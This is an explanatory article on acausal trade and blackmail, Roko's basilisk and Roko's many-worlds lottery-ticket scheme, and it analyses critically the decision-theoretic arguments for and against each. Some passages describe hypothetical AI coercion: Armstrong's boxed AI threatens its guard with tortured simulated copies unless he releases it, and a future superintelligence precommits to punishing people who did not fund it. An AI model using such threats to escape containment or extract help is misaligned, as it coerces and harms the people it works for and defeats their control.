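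An agent may also care only about its own effect on the world. Armstrong had earlier considered giving AIs such goals to stop them from cooperating acausally. A comment on *Acausal trade barriers* summarizes his proposal by saying that trade fails if an agent stops valuing "how much of X" there is and instead values how much it has added itself. An agent need not care about things beyond its reach, although Fox had argued that it easily can, since people are upset by suffering in distant countries and in the remote past.

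The agents also have to divide the gains without speaking, and they may have different ideas of what is fair. Armstrong expected agents with the broadest notions of fairness to have the most partners but to gain less from each. Some agents may also use threats instead of offers, a risk the next section discusses.

Armstrong set aside one radical way around these barriers, in which agents honour a deal they might have made before knowing which goals they would have. Under this deal, everyone serves a mixture of all possible goals. An updateless agent might consider itself bound by the deal. Armstrong compared it to selling insurance against non-existence to agents that already exist and have their own goals, and so gain nothing by signing. If agents did honour such deals, they would all pursue one combined goal, and it would make little sense to call them separate traders.

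He thought the main obstacles to acausal trade were practical, and that they could prevent it entirely. But there might be so many possible partners that a good deal of trade would happen anyway. In his simple model, a hundred potential partners, each with a 10% chance of existing, are together worth as much as one certain partner, if an agent knows what they want and they all reason about the trade in the same way.

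## Roko's basilisk: the argument that a future AI would punish those who did not help

The best-known case of acausal blackmail comes from a LessWrong post of 23 July 2010, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". In it, a user called Roko suggested that a future friendly superintelligence might punish people who knew how much depended on creating it but gave too little money to the cause. A commenter compared the idea to the lethal image in David Langford's science fiction story "BLIT", a "basilisk" named after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. Another user wrote of "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011, and that became the usual name.

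Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours. Later writers know its wording mainly from passages quoted in the *Roko's basilisk* articles on RationalWiki and the LessWrong wiki. RationalWiki, a sceptics' website, treats the affair with some scorn.

Roko was an intern at the Singularity Institute when he wrote the post. The day before, he had posted about how hard it is for a committed altruist to give everything to a cause without feeling guilty about neglecting loved ones. The idea of the threat came partly from others. According to RationalWiki, people at the institute were already discussing something like it by July 2010, and a researcher who had been Roko's roommate in Oxford later wrote that the post drew on garbled versions of work they had discussed there.

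### The threat, step by step

Roko described an "ominous possibility". If humanity succeeds in building a friendly superintelligence, that AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. Existential risks are dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. With the assumptions filled in from the rest of the post, the argument runs roughly as follows:

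1. Humans may one day build a superintelligence that takes sole control of the future and pursues coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the goal that Yudkowsky had proposed for a friendly AI.
2. This AI would want to have existed sooner. More than 150,000 people die every day, and until the AI exists, some catastrophe could stop humans from ever building it.
3. Some people alive today know this and could help by giving money.
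4. Some of them would give more if they expected punishment for giving less. The punishment, in a sentence that IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* also quotes, "would act as an incentive to get people to donate more".
5. These people can work out what the AI would do, and the AI can work out what they would do, by simulating them.
6. The AI will stick to a policy of punishment if the policy does more good than harm overall, even though the people it punishes can no longer help.
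7. It may therefore punish those who knew and gave too little, or simulations of them if they have died.

The threat applies only to people who know about the problem, because nobody else can respond to it. Roko pictured a future of "fun and plenty" for those who had ignored existential risk and "a living hell for a significant fraction of current existential risk reducers", perhaps the least generous half. He added that anyone who gave more out of fear would make the AI even more likely to want to punish them. Some commenters complained that reading the post had put them in danger. Roko admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but called the injustice "oh-so-very utilitarian", meaning that it would follow from caring only about total welfare. He then offered donors a way to satisfy the AI for the price of a lottery ticket.

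### Armstrong's boxed AI and blackmailing baron

Stuart Armstrong had published two related puzzles on LessWrong earlier that year. In the one from February 2010, an AI confined to a computer threatens its guard, Dave. It says it will create several million conscious copies of him, all in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and torture for a thousand subjective years each copy that refuses to release it. Then it asks how certain Dave is that he is outside the computer. If the copies have had the same experiences as Dave, he should put the chance that he is the original at less than one in a million. This is an ordinary threat from an AI that already exists and can speak to its victim. RationalWiki points out that Roko did not argue that you might already be the simulation. His donors instead have to fear for a simulation that a later AI will create.

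Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation*, from March 2010, is closer to Roko's argument. It describes a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at an institute workshop. In the model, a baron and a countess have had an affair, and the baron demands money to keep quiet. Each cell gives the baron's payoff first and the countess's second.

| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
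| Baron stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

The baron can choose among four policies: always reveal, never reveal, reveal only if she pays, or reveal only if she refuses. He assumes that the countess will know his policy and respond in the way that is best for her. If he reveals only when she refuses, she loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so she pays and he gets 10. Under each of the other policies she does better by refusing, and he gets 0 or −100. He therefore chooses blackmail, and since he never has to carry out the threat, it doesn't matter how much doing so would hurt him. Armstrong remarks that the baron could just as well threaten to burn down his own palace or to switch on an unfriendly AI.

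This result depends on the countess treating the baron's policy as fixed while he chooses it with her reaction in mind. Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage", and two agents cannot both hold it over each other. If the countess held it, she would adopt a policy of never paying. The baron would then have to choose between revealing the affair and losing 100, or staying silent and losing nothing.

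### Was Roko asking for donations?

Many retellings present the basilisk as an argument for helping to build the AI. *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, published in The Conversation, discusses what to do about an all-powerful AI that might punish us for eternity if we don't help create it. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) describes a benevolent AI that coerces people into building it by threatening to clone them and torture the clones. According to RationalWiki, the idea suggests that people should accept certain beliefs about the future of AI or help fund its development.

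Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, objected in 2015 that describing the basilisk as a fundraising argument gets Roko's conclusion backwards. Someone who believes that an AI would torture its lukewarm supporters may reasonably conclude that nobody should build it. A commenter on Roko's post said that threats of torture would sooner bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's door than bring in money. Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. He wanted developers to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". Bensinger also complained that people who called the basilisk a fundraising argument never gave an example of anyone using it to raise funds.

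Roko's comments support Bensinger. Roko seems to have seen the threat as a reason to change the AI's design, but he also thought that individuals should protect themselves in the meantime in case someone did build such an AI. When a commenter asked whether he was really carrying out the plan in his post, he answered "sure".

### How a later agent might threaten an earlier one

Writers on LessWrong often explain the mechanism with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice has an exact copy of Bob's source code, although Bob will not exist until later. Bob is programmed to do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money and things she hates if she has not. Alice learns this from the code and so has a reason to leave the money, which means Bob has threatened her without sending any message.

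If Bob follows causal decision theory, he cannot do this. By the time he exists, Alice has already made her decision, so punishing her would waste resources, and she can see from his code that he won't do it. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he reasons that Alice's accurate model of him must give the same output as he does. So if he would punish her for not paying, she will have expected that and probably paid. Even then, Alice should pay only if she thinks Bob is likely enough to exist. If paying costs her 10 and the punishment costs her 100, as in the countess's case, the chance must be above 10%.

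A superintelligence in Bob's position would face many potential donors. Suppose it gains 10 units from one person's help and loses 1 unit by punishing one person. The table shows what the AI gets from three kinds of people.

| | Helps only if the AI would punish refusal | Never gives in | Helps anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI punishes those who don't help | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| AI never punishes | 0 | 0 | 10 |

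Once the AI exists, the donations have either arrived or not, and each punishment only makes it worse off by 1. Punishment can still benefit the AI as a policy judged in advance, if enough people give in. If *g* is the share who give in among people who would not help anyway, and one person's help is worth 10, the policy is worth 10 × *g* − (1 − *g*). This is positive if *g* is above one in eleven, or about 9%. If one person's help is worth no more than the AI loses by punishing one person, more than half must give in.

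One person's help could be worth very little. The novelist Charles Stross argued that if an AI reaches superintelligence by repeatedly improving a simpler program, people today have only a remote influence on it. Holding them responsible, he wrote, would be like "punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother" for what her descendants did. A defender of the basilisk argument could answer that the AI would add up the small effects of many donors and that each day gained would save 150,000 lives.

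### Would a friendly AI torture anyone?

Yudkowsky thought it obvious that a friendly AI would not torture people who hadn't helped it exist. In a comment that RationalWiki quotes, he put the probability at "~0" and said that if he had expected a particular design to do this, he would have built a different AI.

Roko justified the punishment by the number of lives it would save, a kind of reasoning that already had supporters on LessWrong. In 2007 Yudkowsky himself had argued that torturing one person for fifty years would be better than letting a dust speck get into each person's eye, if the number of people was enormous enough. Roko could reasonably ask why an AI built on the same community's ideas would not torture a few thousand donors to save millions.

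But an AI that followed CEV would act where people's improved wishes agree, rather than add up welfare. It is hard to imagine wide agreement on torturing people who had already done more than almost everyone else to reduce the danger. The threat could also easily fail as an incentive. Someone who expects an AI to torture its less generous supporters has a good reason to stop supporting the project, which is roughly how Roko reacted.

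Later versions of the argument avoid the moral objection by replacing the friendly AI with one that has some arbitrary goal and wants to have existed sooner, or in more possible worlds. This also removes much of the reason to help it, since the institute's donors were giving money to prevent an AI like that.

### Why bother to carry out the threat?

In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that the most obvious obstacle was that the AI would have no incentive to follow through, because punishing people later cannot change what they did earlier. He did not think this settled the question. Decision theories that let two agents cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma also reject the assumption that only the physical effects of an act count. An updateless agent, for example, might punish people who had not donated for the same reason that it pays $100 after losing Nesov's coin toss.

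These theories don't necessarily favour threats. The LessWrong wiki distinguishes an agent's ability to carry out an acausal threat from its vulnerability to one, adding that "it is not clear that such theories can be blackmailed". If they can, the blackmail would require a great deal of shared information and trust to succeed.

Yudkowsky's stronger objection was that any blackmailer would rather have people believe the threat than spend resources carrying it out. A donor alarmed by a blog post gives the money before the AI exists. If the donor would have been just as alarmed even if the AI were never going to punish anyone, the AI gains nothing from a policy of punishing people.

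This changes the earlier calculation. Let *t* be the chance that a person who gives in would have refused if the AI's real policy were not to punish. The advantage of actually punishing is then 10 × *g* × *t* − (1 − *g*). If half of the people give in, punishment is worthwhile only if *t* is above 10%. If *t* is one in a thousand, the AI gains 0.005 units per person from actually punishing and loses 0.5.

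A defender can say that an AI with a galaxy's resources would need so few of them for punishment that even a tiny *t* would be enough. The AI might also punish people in only a few randomly chosen worlds. According to one LessWrong commenter, someone in an earlier debate asked whether a superintelligence could make the relevant probability smaller than one in 10^24, and Nate Soares answered "Flatly: yes." Nobody has derived such a number. But an AI that cares about human welfare would also count the suffering as a reason not to punish, and that suffering doesn't shrink as the AI gains resources.

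### Can a human predict a superintelligence?

For *t* to be high, a person has to know the AI well enough to tell a real threat from a bluff. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to expose themselves to the threat even if they tried. In another comment he compared the basilisk to the *Necronomicon*, H. P. Lovecraft's fictional book of dangerous knowledge. He said that even if everything else in the argument were right, you would still need fairly detailed knowledge of the monster Cthulhu before it started trying to eat your soul. RationalWiki compares a person modelling a superintelligence to an ant modelling a human, and suggests that the supposed simulation is really a story people put together from their own fears.

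However, agents may not need a complete model of each other. In *Acausal normalcy*, a post about how agents without contact might reach agreements, Critch recommends arguments or formal proofs over simulations, because two agents simulating each other could get stuck in an endless loop. Perhaps a person needs to understand only the part of the AI that decides whether to punish.

That part may be no easier to know. Even with a convincing argument that some AI would punish, a person can't check whether the actual AI would accept the argument or whether another part of its mind would overrule it. Duclaux and colleagues studied this problem of undetectable deviations in simple programs.

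The AI would also need to know enough about a person to copy them accurately. RationalWiki argues that if the person died long before the AI existed, much of that information will have been lost, and recovering it would mean reversing entropy, the physical tendency of ordered traces to disperse. This objection is weaker for people who are still alive when the AI arrives, since it could punish them directly. People who die before then have little reason to give in if they would not fear a copy's pain as their own, so a well-informed AI has little reason to copy them.

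### Rival AIs and Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that one should live as a believer because God may exist and may grant eternal happiness. If the reward is infinite, any finite sacrifice is worth making, however small the probability. Many people have noticed the basilisk's resemblance to this argument. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* calls it a "transhumanist Pascal's Wager", and the scholarly article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines such thought experiments as a kind of implicit religion. Roko's argument differs in that the punishment is very large but finite, the sacrifice is all of one's spare income, and he promised donors only an escape from punishment.

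The usual reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish people who believe for the sake of a reward. Similarly, there are many possible AIs, and one of them might punish people who helped a rival or gave in to threats. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a supercomputer hates humanity for having created it and tortures the last five people alive. If people expected an AI like that one, they would do better to obstruct AI research than to fund it. Yudkowsky had pointed out in the original discussion that an opposing AI was as easy to imagine as Roko's, and RationalWiki reports that Roko himself said in 2020 that the "many gods" reply defeats the basilisk.

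The AI might have to apply this reasoning to itself, because it could not rule out that a more powerful AI was simulating it to see how it would treat humans.

Some people on LessWrong answer that these possibilities are not equally likely. Almost any AI with a goal would benefit from existing sooner, whereas only an unusual one would punish people for helping it. And because the basilisk is famous, it might serve as a focal point, an option that agents converge on without communicating. Others reply that an idea's fame among humans is weak evidence of which AI they will build, and that making one AI more likely usually makes another less likely.

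The reply works even if the possibilities don't cancel exactly. Suppose the chance that an AI will punish people for not helping is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that another will punish them just as severely for helping is 0.9 in 1,000. Helping lowers the total risk by only 1 in 10,000. If the larger estimate is more than 10% too high, helping increases the risk. Nobody can estimate the motives of unbuilt superintelligences with anything like this precision.

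### Small probabilities and Pascal's mugging

RationalWiki also lists about a dozen conditions that must all hold for the basilisk to work. Six of them are enough to show the effect:

- Someone builds an AI that wants to have existed sooner.
- It reasons acausally.
- It is willing to punish.
- It can reconstruct the target accurately.
- The target can tell its real policy from a bluff.
- What happens to the reconstruction matters to the target.

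If each of the six conditions has a 10% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance of all six is one in a million. At 50% each, it is one in 64. In December 2010 Roko estimated the danger at "More like 1/500 type numbers", which would correspond to about 35% per condition. Multiplying the probabilities shows that a detailed story is less likely than it feels, but someone who finds every step fairly plausible can still end up with a worrying number.

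A commenter on the original post thought that even a probability of one in a billion was too high. Roko replied that 10^50 lives were at stake, which could outweigh even a probability that small. A one-in-a-billion chance of affecting 10^50 lives is worth 10^41 lives in expectation.

This is the reasoning in Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky described in 2007. A stranger asks for a small sum and claims to have the power to help or harm an astronomical number of people. The victim thinks the claim is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to make up for that. Most people conclude that something is wrong with multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number of lives, though there is no agreed rule for when to stop. Roko's former roommate recalled that in their conversations neither of them had been keen to make huge sacrifices in cases like this.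 The large number also doesn't solve the problem of rival AIs, because if 10^50 lives depend on which AI humans build, a donor who helps the wrong one puts those same lives at risk.

### A later argument that the threat works

A more recent LessWrong post argues that the basilisk may work on humans after all. It considers an AI that simply wants to exist, rather than one that follows CEV. It argues that the case for punishment is short enough for a human and a superintelligence to share, so the human needn't understand the rest of the AI's mind. It cites people's fear of the basilisk as evidence that the threat can influence them. It adds that advanced minds might observe a norm against extorting one another, but that this norm might exclude humans, much as humans exclude most other animals from their own norms. The author notes that LessWrong users disagree about which objection is right,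 and concludes that a rational person who has already thought deeply about the basilisk would try to speed up AI development.

Yudkowsky's objection about bluffing applies to the point about fear. People are afraid of the basilisk because of Roko's post and its many retellings, and they would be equally afraid if no future AI ever punished anyone. An AI could therefore take advantage of that fear without punishing anyone. The author considers a version of this objection, in which the AI goes through the argument in an isolated part of its mind and then ignores the result, and replies that if the AI can logically discard the argument, a human who thought it sound must have been mistaken. That is true, but it doesn't establish that the argument is sound, which the post needed to show.

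Disagreement among critics about which objection is fatal is also weak evidence for the basilisk. If five independent objections each had a 50% chance of being fatal, the argument would have about a 3% chance of surviving them all, even if every critic preferred a different one. The post mentions a 0.1% probability of the basilisk without deriving it, and appeals to how terrible the torture would be. It doesn't show that people who hurry AI along are safer from other possible AIs than people who don't. Following its advice could also hasten the arrival of the kind of AI its author fears.

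### Refusing, and the race to commit first

In his reply to Roko, Yudkowsky wrote that there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which you "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". If the AI can predict each person accurately, it gains nothing by punishing someone who never gives in. RationalWiki argues that an accurate simulation of you would also refuse, which makes the threat useless, and that an inaccurate one isn't you, so you need not fear for it.

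The AI might respond by committing to punish everyone who fails to help, whatever it predicts about each of them. It would lose a little on each person who refused and gain from each who gave in. Refusing would then protect no one if enough other people complied (about 9% in the earlier example). The real share is surely far lower, since hardly anyone who hears of the basilisk gives away all their spare income in response. An AI that looked at how people actually behave would therefore expect to lose more from this policy than it gained.

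The discussion under *The Blackmail Equation* shows why the matter is harder between two capable agents. One commenter asked what would stop the countess from committing never to respond to blackmail. Another replied, "Who precommits first wins." If the baron has already bound himself to reveal the affair unless she pays, her vow comes too late. A third objected that "first" is meaningless because an agent's source code determines from the start what it will do, regardless of when the commitment is announced.

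Writers on LessWrong later called this problem a commitment race. Each side gains by fixing its policy before it considers the other's, so each has a reason to commit while it still knows very little. If the baron has bound himself to reveal the affair unless the countess pays, and she has bound herself never to pay, he reveals it and both get −100. Some people who worry about the basilisk fear they have already lost such a race because they thought about the threat before deciding to refuse. An updateless reasoner would say that the date of the decision doesn't matter, and that people can do now what they would have wanted to commit to earlier. But the AI can use the same reasoning to justify its threat.

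A third party could change the blackmailer's incentives. In Armstrong's story, the countess's brother, an archduke, threatens to shoot the baron if he blackmails her. Yudkowsky similarly suggested that a friendly AI could cancel out whatever blackmailers gained, leaving them no motive. But the archduke is also making a threat, and a baron who followed a rule of ignoring all threats would ignore it.

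The rule of accepting trades and refusing blackmail therefore needs a definition of blackmail. The natural test is whether the other agent would leave you worse off than if it had never dealt with you, but this requires a default to compare against. If an AI gives generous donors a wonderful life and everyone else a comfortable one, whether it is rewarding the donors or punishing the others depends on what people could otherwise have expected. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a LessWrong post on this question, considers defining the default by how much an agent spends merely to influence others, but its author did not see a clear way to make this precise.

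Yudkowsky later wrote that under his kind of decision theory, rational agents should ignore blackmail, including threats meant to stop them from ignoring it. In 2010 he had been more careful, saying that a proof would have to wait for a better version of timeless decision theory. No one has yet proved in general that an agent following any of the logical theories will resist every threat and still accept every worthwhile trade. In Armstrong's model, the baron wins because the countess treats his policy as fixed, and if the roles are reversed, she wins. A theory that guaranteed her safety would have to explain why she should have the stronger position when they can predict each other equally well.

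## The lottery-ticket proposal: getting rich in another branch

Roko offered his lottery-ticket proposal as an answer to the basilisk's threat and to a problem he had raised the day before. In *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, published on 22 July 2010, he complained that people who give generously to the most effective causes suffer for it in their private lives.

### The altruist's burden

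A standard example in public choice theory, the economic study of politics, is a tariff that costs each household a few dollars a year and brings a handful of producers millions. The producers lobby hard for it, while most households never notice. Roko argued that a serious donor creates the opposite pattern. The donor's partner, children and friends each lose a lot of money and attention, while billions of strangers each gain a tiny amount. The family and friends have a reason to punish the donor, and the strangers don't know that the donor exists. Markets avoid this problem by paying people for what they do for others, but charity has no such mechanism.

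Roko mostly meant social punishment. Friends find the donor weird, potential partners avoid them, and having little left to spend on visible luxuries lowers their status. The causes he thought most efficient, those concerned with existential risk, made a donor seem even weirder. He described strained relations with his own family and wrote that a partner had pressured someone "vitally important" in the movement to do less. He also cited experiments in which thoughts of romance led men to spend more on conspicuous luxuries and made women more helpful in public but not in private. He called these studies only a small amount of evidence, and they now look weaker because David Shanks and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce effects of this kind in 2015.

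One commenter answered that partners want attention and would resent any expensive hobby just as much. Another suggestion was to find different friends, since in some circles it was almost embarrassing not to support a charity. Others said a person who gave about 5% of their spare income to a conventional charity could be happier for it. Roko agreed that giving some amounts suits a donor better than giving nothing or everything, but he maintained that the best amount for the donor, which might be zero, was not the best for the world.

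The burden is light for someone content to give 5%, but it becomes crushing if only giving everything is enough, as the threat in Roko's next post required.

### How the ticket was supposed to work

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* describes the scheme, which comes down to four steps:

1. The donor buys a ticket in a lottery whose result depends on a quantum-random event.
2. Before the draw, the donor makes a firm precommitment to give all the winnings to AI research.
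3. If many-worlds is correct, the ticket wins in some branch. The version of the donor there becomes rich and hands over the money.
4. The future AI counts this as the donor's side of the bargain, so it spares the versions who lost as well.

Roko called the proposal the quantum billionaire trick, which suggests a larger scheme than buying one lottery ticket. A donor could, for example, bet $1,000, double or nothing, on a fair quantum coin toss and keep betting everything. Twenty wins in a row would turn the $1,000 into about $1.05 billion. Under many-worlds, some version of the donor is certain to win all twenty tosses, but that branch has a weight of only 1/1,048,576.

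The precommitment matters because losers pay only for the ticket and have no winnings to give, so the AI has to judge them by what the winner would do. But the winner would face the altruist's burden on a much larger scale. A partner who objected to gifts of $5,000 would surely object to a gift of $300 million. Keeping 1% would leave the family with $3 million and might settle the argument, but the scheme called for giving all of it. If the AI predicts that the winner would back out, it has no reason to spare the losers.

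The post also brought in acausal trade with unfriendly AIs in other branches, an idea that later writers developed into plans for trading for humanity's survival. In the comments, a user called PeerInfinity mentioned "rescue simulations", which another LessWrong user later explained. A friendly AI cannot undo past suffering, but it could run many simulations of history in which someone about to suffer is saved at the last moment. A person facing something terrible could then hope to be in one of them. The second user was trying to show how absurd such hopes and fears about superintelligences were.

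Yudkowsky did not think humans should attempt any of these trades. In a comment reproduced in the LessWrong wiki's *Roko's basilisk*, he told Roko that if some were worth making, they were "exactly the sort of thing you leave up to an FAI" (a friendly AI).

### What the ticket is worth

A $2 ticket with a one in 300 million chance of winning $300 million has odds close to those of the American Powerball lottery. In a single world, the expected donation is $300 million divided by 300 million, or $1. In many-worlds, the corresponding figure is the sum of each branch's donation multiplied by its weight.

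| | Donation in the winning branch (weight 1 in 300 million) | Donation in all other branches | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor gives $2 directly | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Donor buys the ticket | $300 million | $0 | $1 |

The total is the same $1, so many-worlds adds nothing to the value of the ticket. The donor would do twice as well by sending the $2 directly to the cause. The billionaire version is no better, because a billion dollars at a weight of about one in a million is worth the $1,000 the donor started with, even if the bets are perfectly fair. If whoever takes the bets keeps an average of 1% each time, twenty rounds reduce that value to about $818.

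A gamble can still make sense if a large sum does more good per dollar than a small one. Commenters on Roko's post of 22 July had argued about whether more money would help the Singularity Institute. Wei Dai wrote that money helps with nearly everything, and that a paid team with a building would probably achieve more than part-time volunteers. A critic of the institute answered that it should give its money away or throw parties, "because money isn't the limiting factor in making math breakthroughs happen". Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't have done his work alongside a day job.

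These views could all be right, but for different amounts of money. Another commenter understood that the institute hoped eventually to support at least ten full-time researchers. If each cost $100,000 a year, $300 million would pay for all ten for three centuries. Most of that money would do more good if it were spread over the branches where the institute was short of funds. But if the institute needed $100 million for a project that would be useless half-finished, a small chance of getting the whole sum could be worth more than a certain small gift.

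Neither case depends on many-worlds, and neither do donor lotteries. Some members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, have run these since 2016 for a similar reason. Participants pool their donations, and the winner of a random draw decides where all the money goes. The winner then has good reason to spend weeks on the decision, and nobody else has to. The organiser takes no cut, unlike in a state lottery.

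### Would the AI accept it?

Suppose the ticket loses here, and years later someone in this branch builds the AI. The winnings may have sped up research in another branch, but an AI that cares only about its own branch has received nothing. An AI that cares about each branch in proportion to that branch's weight has received the equivalent of $1. If the donor has $10,000 a year to spare, $1 is a very small fraction of what the threat demanded.

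An AI that judged its policy in advance, as the basilisk argument requires, would refuse to count lottery tickets as contributions. A defender of the scheme could say that the AI would reward willingness, as a lender might forgive a debtor who had made every effort to pay. But the only purpose of the threat was to make people contribute more, and if the AI spared everyone with a ticket and a sincere promise, every frightened donor would buy a ticket. A thousand donors with $10,000 each to spare would then provide $1,000 in weighted terms instead of $10 million.

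If the AI wants only that *some* version of the donor pay in full, the donor doesn't need a ticket. Many-worlds already gives a tiny weight to branches in which a stranger leaves the donor a fortune and the donor gives it all to AI research. It also gives some weight to branches in which the donor wins the lottery, breaks the promise and keeps the money, because a precommitment makes an act very likely but not certain. The AI would therefore find both versions who paid and versions who cheated, whether or not the donor is sincere. To tell a sincere donor from an insincere one, it has to compare the weights of those branches, and by that measure the ticket is worth $1 again.

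The ticket is unnecessary for anyone who follows Yudkowsky's rule of ignoring blackmail, and it gives very little protection to anyone who takes the threat seriously. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* (2015), Bensinger stressed that LessWrong users had not generally accepted Roko's arguments.

### Do branch weights have to guide choice?

These calculations all multiply what a branch contains by the branch's weight. A defender of the proposal could object that the winner is as real as the losers, and that it isn't obvious why a real person should count for only one part in 300 million.

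The physicist David Deutsch gave an answer in 1999. He argued that anyone who believes in many-worlds and makes consistent choices has to treat branch weights exactly as other people treat probabilities. The philosopher David Wallace developed the argument over the following decade into a formal proof from a list of axioms. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

1. A device measures an electron's spin, and "up" and "down" each have a weight of one half. In one game the player receives $100 on "up", and in another the player receives $100 on "down". After paying out, the device erases its record of the spin.
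2. Both games now lead to the same physical situation, with $100 in one half of the weight and nothing in the other. A player who cares only about the money has no reason to prefer either game, so branches of equal weight must count equally.
3. Now let "up" have a weight of two-thirds and "down" one-third. Some irrelevant quantum event then splits the "up" branch into two branches of one-third each. This changes nothing that the player cares about.
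4. There are now three branches of equal weight, and by step 2 they count equally. A prize on "up" appears in two of them, so it must count twice as much as a prize on "down".
5. The same method works for any weights that are fractions. Any other weight lies as close as one likes to a fraction, so the rule extends to all of them.

If the proof is sound, the lottery winner's branch counts for one part in 300 million, and the ticket is worth $1.

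Step 3 assumes that splitting a branch does not matter in itself. Wallace defends this assumption against the objection that two branches full of happy people are better than one. He argues that decoherence does not produce a definite number of branches. The count, unlike the weights, depends on how finely one describes the world, so a person who tried to maximise the number of good branches could not know which acts did so.

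Other critics object to the claim that consistency alone settles the matter. The philosopher Huw Price pointed out that in many-worlds the losers exist, whereas in a single world an unlucky outcome that never occurs has no victims. A person in many-worlds might therefore reasonably accept a lower weighted average to keep any branch from faring very badly. The physicist Adrian Kent described models in which branches have weights that play no part in rational choice, and argued that people can break some of Wallace's axioms without being irrational. The philosopher David Albert offered a deliberately silly rule, on which you care more about the branches in which you are fatter, and saw nothing inconsistent in it.

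David Baker objected in 2007 that the argument is circular. Decoherence leaves a little interference between branches, and ignoring it because its weight is very small seems to assume that things of small weight don't matter. Hilary Greaves agreed that a rational agent should follow the weights, but she thought the agent isn't uncertain about anything, so the weights measure how much to care about each of one's future selves. On her reading, the ticket is still worth $1.

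The ticket's defenders can draw some support from Kent, because if consistent people may weigh branches as they like, someone may care most about the branch that does best. But the defenders also need a reason to care this way, and a reason to expect the AI to share the preference. Price's concern for fairness counts against the ticket, since the scheme takes a little from nearly every branch to make one enormously rich.

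Yudkowsky thought that many-worlds should change almost nothing about ordinary decisions. In "Living in Many Worlds", a 2008 essay, he wrote that people should nearly always make the same choice whether they think something has a 90% probability or will happen in nine worlds out of ten. If a wonderful or terrible world has a weight of one in a quadrillion, he advised readers to let it move them a quadrillionth as much, or not to think about it if they couldn't manage that. By this standard, a donor who buys the ticket should feel about one 300-millionth of the satisfaction of giving away a fortune. However, since so many possible people already exist in some branch, he found it more attractive to care about how well people live than about how many more of them one can create.

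### If one surviving branch is nearly as good as many

Multiplying by weight and adding also assumes that each additional bit of weight is as valuable as the last. That seems right for most donations but less obviously right for human survival, because one might think it matters most that humanity survives *somewhere*, and that each further branch adds less. *splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a comparison with the Mona Lisa. A perfect duplicate of the painting might be worth less than the original.

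A comment in that discussion gives an example in which one course of action is safe, another leads to catastrophe with 98% probability, and nobody knows which is which. If humanity decides by tossing an ordinary coin, taken here to land the same way in every branch, the chance of catastrophe is 49%. With a quantum coin the average chance is the same, but half of the branches take each course, so the half that take the safe one are sure to survive. The probability that at least 40% of future worlds survive therefore rises from 50% to 100%.

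Whether this is an improvement depends on how value grows with *w*, the share of branches that survive. If a 2% chance of survival counts as survival in 2% of the branches, the ordinary coin gives *w* = 1 or *w* = 0.02 with equal probability, while the quantum coin gives *w* = 0.51 for certain.

| | Ordinary coin | Quantum coin |
|---|---|---|
| Value equal to *w* | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Value equal to √*w* | 0.57 | 0.71 |

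Someone who values survival in proportion to *w* should be indifferent between the coins, and would always act on their better guess about which course was safe, however slight its advantage. Someone who values survival as √*w* should strongly prefer the quantum coin, and would toss it even when they thought one course was more likely to be safe, unless they were more than about two-thirds sure of it.

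The commenter doubted that this would achieve much, because there are already so many branches that one coin toss is "astronomically unlikely" to decide whether any of them survive. The proposer became less enthusiastic after reading this, and later added a friend's observation that molecular noise influences how the parents' DNA is reshuffled when the body makes eggs and sperm. Branches that separated a few generations ago therefore contain partly different people, who presumably make different decisions about dangerous technology.

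The objection is decisive against anyone who cares only that at least one branch survives, but weaker against someone who wants a substantial share to survive. If accidents of history led to the safe course in branches with only a millionth of the total weight, a quantum coin would raise that share to a half.

This way of valuing branches can also favor buying the lottery ticket, but only in very unusual circumstances. Suppose that $300 million would save humanity, and that humanity would otherwise die out in every branch. For someone who values √*w*, buying the ticket is then worth about 1/17,000 as much as survival in every branch, instead of 1/300,000,000. If humanity already survives in 10% of branches, the ticket adds only about 1/190,000,000. A donor would see special value in the ticket only if they cared rather little about how many branches survive and also believed that almost none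 will.

### Is an ordinary lottery quantum-random?

The scheme also fails if the ticket loses in every branch, which could happen if quantum events don't affect the draw. Many lotteries draw numbers by tumbling balls in a drum, and each collision magnifies tiny differences in the balls' positions. The physicists Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips estimated in a 2014 paper that for colliding billiard balls, about eight collisions are enough for quantum uncertainty to determine what happens next. They argued that even a coin toss is random because of quantum noise, which slightly disturbs the timing of nerve signals in the hand. If they are right, a machine that tumbles balls for several seconds produces different winning numbers in different branches.

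Some lotteries use a computer to generate the numbers. An ordinary program uses fixed arithmetic to turn a starting number into a long, random-looking sequence. If the starting number is the same in every branch that splits off after the donor picks a ticket, the ticket either wins in practically all of them or loses in practically all of them. A donor who wants to be sure that the result depends on a quantum event can use a device that sends single photons at a half-silvered mirror, which is available through a phone app called Universe Splitter.

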